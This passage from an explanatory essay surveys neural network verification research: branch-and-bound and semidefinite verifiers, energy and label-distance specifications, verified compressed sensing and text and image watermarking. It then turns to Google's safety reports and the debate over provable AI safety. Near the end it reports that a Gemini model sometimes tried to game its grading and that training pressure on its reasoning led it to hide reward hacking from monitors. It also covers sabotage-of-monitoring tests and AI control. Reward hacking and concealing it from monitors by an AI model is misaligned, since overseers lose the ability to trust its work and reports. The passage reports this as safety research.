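| Base | 3,172 | 1,352 (25%) | 809 (20%) | 309 (7%) |
| Wide | 6,244 | 1,237 (17%) | 499 (10%) | 166 (4%) |
| Deep | 6,756 | 783 (7%) | 207 (3%) | 10.5 (0%) |
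| COLT, ε = 2/255 | 16,643 | 1,314 (26%) | 842 (22%) | 211 (5%) |
| COLT, ε = 8/255 | 49,411 | 1,461 (36%) | 1,249 (34%) | 667 (14%) |

De Palma and colleagues report that BaDNB cut average verification times by factors of up to 50. That figure is consistent with the result on the deep network, where ERAN needed 546 seconds. On the other networks, BaDNB was about two to four times faster than the next best method. On the base network, ERAN timed out slightly less often than BaDNB, on 5% of properties compared with 7%. The comparisons with ERAN are rough because its results came from the 2020 VNN-COMP verification competition and were run on different hardware.

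### Networks not trained to be verifiable

The networks in that table all came from training methods designed to help verification. For others, even the best linear relaxation is often useless, because it treats each ReLU separately and loses track of how neurons vary together. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, with Bunel among the co-authors, used a tighter relaxation for such networks. It describes a ReLU with input x and output y by three conditions:

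y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y(y − x) ≤ 0

The first two conditions make y at least as large as both 0 and x, and the third forces it to equal one of them, so together they describe the ReLU exactly. The third condition contains products of neuron values. A semidefinite program is a relaxation that handles such products, so it can represent relations between neurons.

Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues had already used this relaxation, but only on small networks. With standard solvers, the memory needed grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons n, and the running time with the sixth. A network with 1,000 neurons would need memory on the order of 10¹² numbers. Dathathri and colleagues turned again to prices. Once every condition has a price, the quantity to bound is a quadratic formula in the neuron values:

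c + ½·vᵀMv

Here v lists all the neuron values, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, with an extra 1 in front, and c and M depend on the Lagrange multipliers. Since v has n + 1 entries, none larger than 1 in size, the formula cannot exceed c plus ½(n + 1) times the largest eigenvalue of M, if that eigenvalue is positive. The eigenvalue measures how far M can stretch a vector. Additional multipliers tighten the bound further. The solver can find the eigenvalue without storing M by repeatedly multiplying M by a vector, which takes only forward and backward passes through the network. Memory use therefore grows only in proportion to n, and the solver can stop at any step with a valid bound.

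The researchers tested the semidefinite method on convolutional networks trained only against attacks. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, they could prove 88% of images safe, compared with 1% using linear relaxations. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share rose from 6% to 40%. (The adversarially trained network in *CTBENCH*, about which a verifier could prove almost nothing, was a different one.) The semidefinite method is incomplete and does not split problems it fails to prove.

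### Later verifiers

The most successful verifier since then, α,β-CROWN, comes from a different research group but has much the same structure as BaDNB. It splits ReLUs, assigns a dual variable to each constraint that a split adds, and optimizes these variables on a GPU for many subproblems at once. One of its rules for choosing splits is a variant of BaDNB's. α,β-CROWN has won VNN-COMP repeatedly since 2021 and can handle some convolutional networks with millions of parameters, but complete verifiers remain far from the scale of large language models, which have billions. Difficulty also depends on the number of ambiguous ReLUs, so a small network with many of them can take longer to verify than a large one with few.

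## Specifications beyond small changes to images, and what followed

Even if a verifier proves that no small change to a photograph's pixels can alter a network's answer, the answer may still be wrong, and an attacker may have no reason to keep the changes small. The group concedes in some of its papers that the guarantee is narrow. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) grant that its practical relevance is open to question, and cite a critique by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. They defend it as a standard problem that captures the main difficulty in building robust image classifiers. That is a good reason to study it, but it does little to show whether a system is safe to use. The 2019 post had called for broader specifications, and Bunel co-wrote four papers that tried to supply them.

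### A pendulum that must not gain energy

Qin and colleagues extended verification to formulas that are not linear in the network's outputs. One of their examples is a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum slowed by friction. It takes the pendulum's horizontal position w, height h and angular velocity ω, and predicts all three a moment later. The energy of a pendulum with mass m and length L is

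E = mgh + ½mL²ω²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Friction only removes energy, so the specification is that E for the predicted state never exceeds E for the current one. The difficulty is the square of ω.

The researchers replace each square with a new variable X, which may take any value in a band. If ω lies between a and b, the band is

ω² ≤ X ≤ (a + b)ω − ab

The upper limit is the straight line joining the two ends of the curve. With ω between 1 and 3, the true square at ω = 2 is 4, but the relaxation allows anything up to 5. With ω between 1.5 and 2.5, it allows only 4.25. The largest possible error is ((b − a)/2)², so halving the range cuts the error to a quarter. The verifier maximises the gain in energy, so it pushes the later energy up and the earlier energy down. The lower limit is exact, so only the later velocity's square adds error. The relaxation replaces each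 ReLU with a triangle, as in other verifiers. If the largest energy gain in this relaxed problem is zero or less, the real network cannot gain energy either.

A pendulum has only three state variables, so Qin and colleagues could compare the relaxation with a brute-force check of 239,000 points. At a perturbation radius of 0.02, the brute-force check found that the specification held within that radius of 73.98% of the test states, and the relaxation proved it for 70.00%. The relaxation was about ten times faster. At a radius of 0.06, the gap between the two grew from 4 to 22 percentage points.

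They then compared two pendulum networks with similar accuracy on ordinary test data, one of which had been trained with an extra penalty for violating the energy rule. At a radius of 0.06, the verifier proved the specification for 64.16% of test states with the penalised network and 34.53% with the other. The 64.16% figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier results for the same network, which imply at most about 52% at this radius. When the researchers had each network predict 200 steps in a row, the penalised network's simulated pendulum followed the true motion closely and came to rest, while the other network's kept swinging. This is a single trajectory, but it shows a fault that did not show up in ordinary test accuracy.

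The same paper has a specification about the meaning of labels. A self-driving car may be able to tolerate mistaking a dog for a cat, but not a tree for another car. So the researchers gave each pair of CIFAR-10 labels a distance d, taken from a dictionary database called WordNet, and required the expected distance between the network's answer and the truth to stay below 0.23. The probabilities come from exponentials of the scores y divided by their sum. Multiplying through by that sum removes the division, which leaves

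Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)·(dⱼ − 0.23) ≤ 0

The exponentials can then be relaxed with straight lines, much like the squares. For radii up to 6/255, the share of images that the verifier proved safe was within 0.9 percentage points of the share on which attacks failed, so the method left very few cases undecided. The gap was wider for a third specification, which limits the error when a system adds two handwritten digits. It reached about 13 percentage points at 6/255, and the researchers suspected that the products of probabilities in the formula were the cause.

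These specifications cover much more about the outputs than earlier ones did, though they are just as local. Qin and colleagues would have preferred to cover every reasonable input, but nobody can say exactly what counts as a reasonable picture of a digit.

### Output length and probability

Wang and colleagues studied whether networks that produce a sequence, such as translation systems, always end their output within a set number of steps. An attacker who can trigger very long outputs could overload an online service. On a German-to-English translator, even random substitutions in a six-token sentence produced an output of 312 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The attacks worked on this practical translator, but the proofs covered only a much smaller network, which reads one to three handwritten digits from a strip. The researchers copied its repeating part once for each output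 step and used an integer programming solver to check whether any permitted image could make the network choose something other than the stop symbol at every step. If no such image exists, the limit holds. With 30 minutes per image, the solver proved the limit for small pixel changes but often ran out of time on larger ones.

Other specifications are probabilistic, because a sensor may be noisy or a network may use random numbers internally. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, required a property to hold for every probability distribution in a given set of input distributions. For example, a network's average confidence should stay low on images unlike its training data, whatever the exact noise. Their method is a dual bound in which the penalty for a mismatch between layers can be any function of the neuron values, so it can account for more than averages.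 They tested it on a CIFAR-10 network that had not been trained for verification, and measured how well the network's confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. An earlier method guaranteed a score of 0%, and theirs guaranteed 29.5%. But random guessing scores 50% on this measure, so the guarantee was too weak to show that the network's confidence can tell the images apart. Under attack the network scored 67.4%, so the true worst case lies between 29.5% and 67.4%. For a small network trained on handwritten characters, the guarantee was 65.0%.

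### A whole task proved correct

All the specifications described so far are partial, because a network can satisfy them and still give wrong answers. In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (2024), Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues instead chose a task with a mathematically defined right answer for every input. They say these are, to their knowledge, the first networks that an automated verifier has proved correct for a precise computational task without human help.

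Compressed sensing means recovering a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. This is possible if most of the entries are zero. Suppose a signal has three entries, exactly one of which is non-zero, with a value between 0.5 and 1. Two measurements are enough:

y₁ = x₁ + x₃, y₂ = x₂ + x₃

If only y₁ is positive, the non-zero entry is x₁. If only y₂ is positive, it is x₂, and if both are, it is x₃. A small network can apply this rule. For the third entry, it can compute

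z₃ = y₁ − ReLU(y₁ − y₂) − 0.25

The first two terms equal the smaller of the two measurements, so z₃ is at least 0.25 when x₃ is non-zero and −0.25 otherwise. No linear formula can do this for every permitted value, so the ReLU is needed.

The networks in the paper do the same for signals with 30, 40 or 50 entries, of which five are non-zero. Each network has one output per entry. The researchers proved that, for every valid signal, each output is positive if its entry is non-zero and negative if its entry is zero. Once the positions of the non-zero entries are known, solving a system of linear equations gives their values.

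For training, Bunel and colleagues searched for the signals on which the network did worst, and added the interval-based penalty from their earlier work on verified training. For the proof, they bounded a linear function over all patterns of non-zero entries at once, because with 50 entries there are about 2.1 million patterns to check separately. (The paper gives 2.1 billion, but the formula it uses gives 2,118,760.) If a non-zero entry lies between ε and 1 and has coefficient c, the least it can contribute is εc when c is positive and c when c is negative. The minimum over all valid signals is the sum of the five smallest contributions.

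When that bound is too loose, the new method uses branch and bound. It creates a case for each possible next non-zero entry, so every split fixes the position of one more. This works better than splitting on whether one particular entry is non-zero. Only a tenth of the patterns have a given entry non-zero, so the case where it is zero is nearly as hard as the original problem. If all five positions are fixed and the bound is still too loose, the method splits the ranges of those entries' values.

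The verifier completed the proof for every network tested, taking from seconds to hours. Proofs took longer with fewer measurements. Bunel and colleagues suggest that the network then has to compute a less linear function, which linear relaxations approximate poorly. Proofs were faster when the measurements were also learned during training. The researchers also verified a network for signals with 15 entries, using five ordinary measurements and four that indicate only whether a value is above a threshold. This took relatively long for such a small problem.

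For signals with 30 entries and 15 measurements, they also compared their network with basis pursuit, a standard method that finds the signal of smallest total size that fits the measurements. An integer programming solver found a signal that basis pursuit gets wrong, whereas the network is proved right on every signal considered. The comparison favours the network, which could exploit the fact that every non-zero entry is at least 0.5. The authors acknowledge that basis pursuit does not use this information. Basis pursuit also works for any set of measurements, while the network has to be retrained and verified again whenever the measurements or the signal size change. The proof assumes exact measurements, which real instruments do not provide.

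This is the group's best answer to the complaint about pixels, because the specification covers the whole task as defined. But Bunel and colleagues note that for most prediction tasks it is hard even to define the correct response to every input.

### Watermarking

Several of the same people also worked on SynthID, Google's system for marking AI-generated content so that a detector can recognise it. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) described the version for text in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, with Bunel, Stanforth, Gowal and Kohli among the co-authors. When a language model chooses its next token, the system draws several candidates and picks one through a knockout tournament scored with a secret key. The winners tend to have high scores, so a detector with the key can check whether a text's scores are higher than chance would explain. In a live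 test on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot, users rated marked and unmarked text about equally.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) described the version for pictures, which Google had by then used on more than ten billion images and video frames. Watermarking resembles the earlier work in that its designers have to expect someone to alter an image on purpose to fool the detector. But the detectors provide only statistical evidence and can make mistakes.

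### How Google assures its largest models

Kohli's group had divided its work into testing, training and proving. Google's recent safety documents describe a lot of testing and training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two lines of defence against a model that knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. The first is to train the model well, partly by using AI systems to help people judge its outputs. The second is to monitor the model and restrict its access, so that it can do less harm if the training fails.

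In practice, Google relies on a set of protocols called the Frontier Safety Framework. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four areas of severe risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation. The report describes the approach to misaligned models as exploratory. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a long section on loss of control, which includes an assessment of whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions. It also covers testing by outside organisations, attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and monitoring after launch. These methods can find failures or limit the damage, but none proves that a failure is impossible.

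Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. In the 2019 programme's terms, these tests are attacks, so how reassuring the result is depends on how strong they were.

Much of the monitoring depends on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and training can make that reasoning less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an analysis from the Argon report of a small training run in which the model's written reasoning affected its reward. Signs of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned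 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run, after the researchers removed this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

Verified training does not have this problem. A network trained with IBP also adapts to the measure used to judge it, but the bound remains correct however the network changes, because it follows mathematically from the weights. A monitor has no such guarantee. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind's alignment researchers write that they are preparing for a time when they can no longer monitor models' reasoning. They would then probably rely on AI control, which means safeguards designed to work even if the model tries to get round them.

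The older vocabulary is still in use. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of international research priorities, divides the development of trustworthy systems into specification, design and verification. It describes verification as assessing whether a system works as specified, a definition broad enough to include testing.

### Could proof work for advanced AI?

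Some researchers want proof to play a much larger part. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a design with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may also be probabilistic, showing for example that the chance of harm is below some limit. Like Kohli and colleagues, they base their case on the limits of testing.

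In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the world only if the model behind it is accurate. For some of the most serious threats, such as an engineered disease, the model would have to describe living bodies in more detail than anyone can measure. Better theorem provers would not solve this problem, because the doubt is about the proof's premises.

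One reply is that a world model need not be complete if it allows every outcome that might be possible, as a relaxation does for a network. The guarantee is then sound as long as the real outcome is one the model allows. But if the model allows too many outcomes, the verifier can prove nothing useful, as with a loose relaxation. Another reply is to start with narrow applications, where engineers already have good models.

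The specification papers partly support both sides. In compressed sensing, the world model is a single equation and the proof covers the whole task. The pendulum proof shows only that a network's predictions respect a law of physics within certain regions. It does not show how accurate they are for a real pendulum. Berrada and colleagues warn that their guarantees depend on modelling the uncertainty accurately. If the model is wrong, they write, people may overestimate a system's reliability, which could be catastrophic in safety-critical uses. Dickson's objection therefore seems strong for a general-purpose assistant, whose effects nobody knows how to model, and much weaker for a component with a narrow job.

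The size of language models is a separate obstacle. Developers could avoid it by having a large model write a small program or controller and verifying that instead. The proof would cover only the program or controller, not anything else the large model does.
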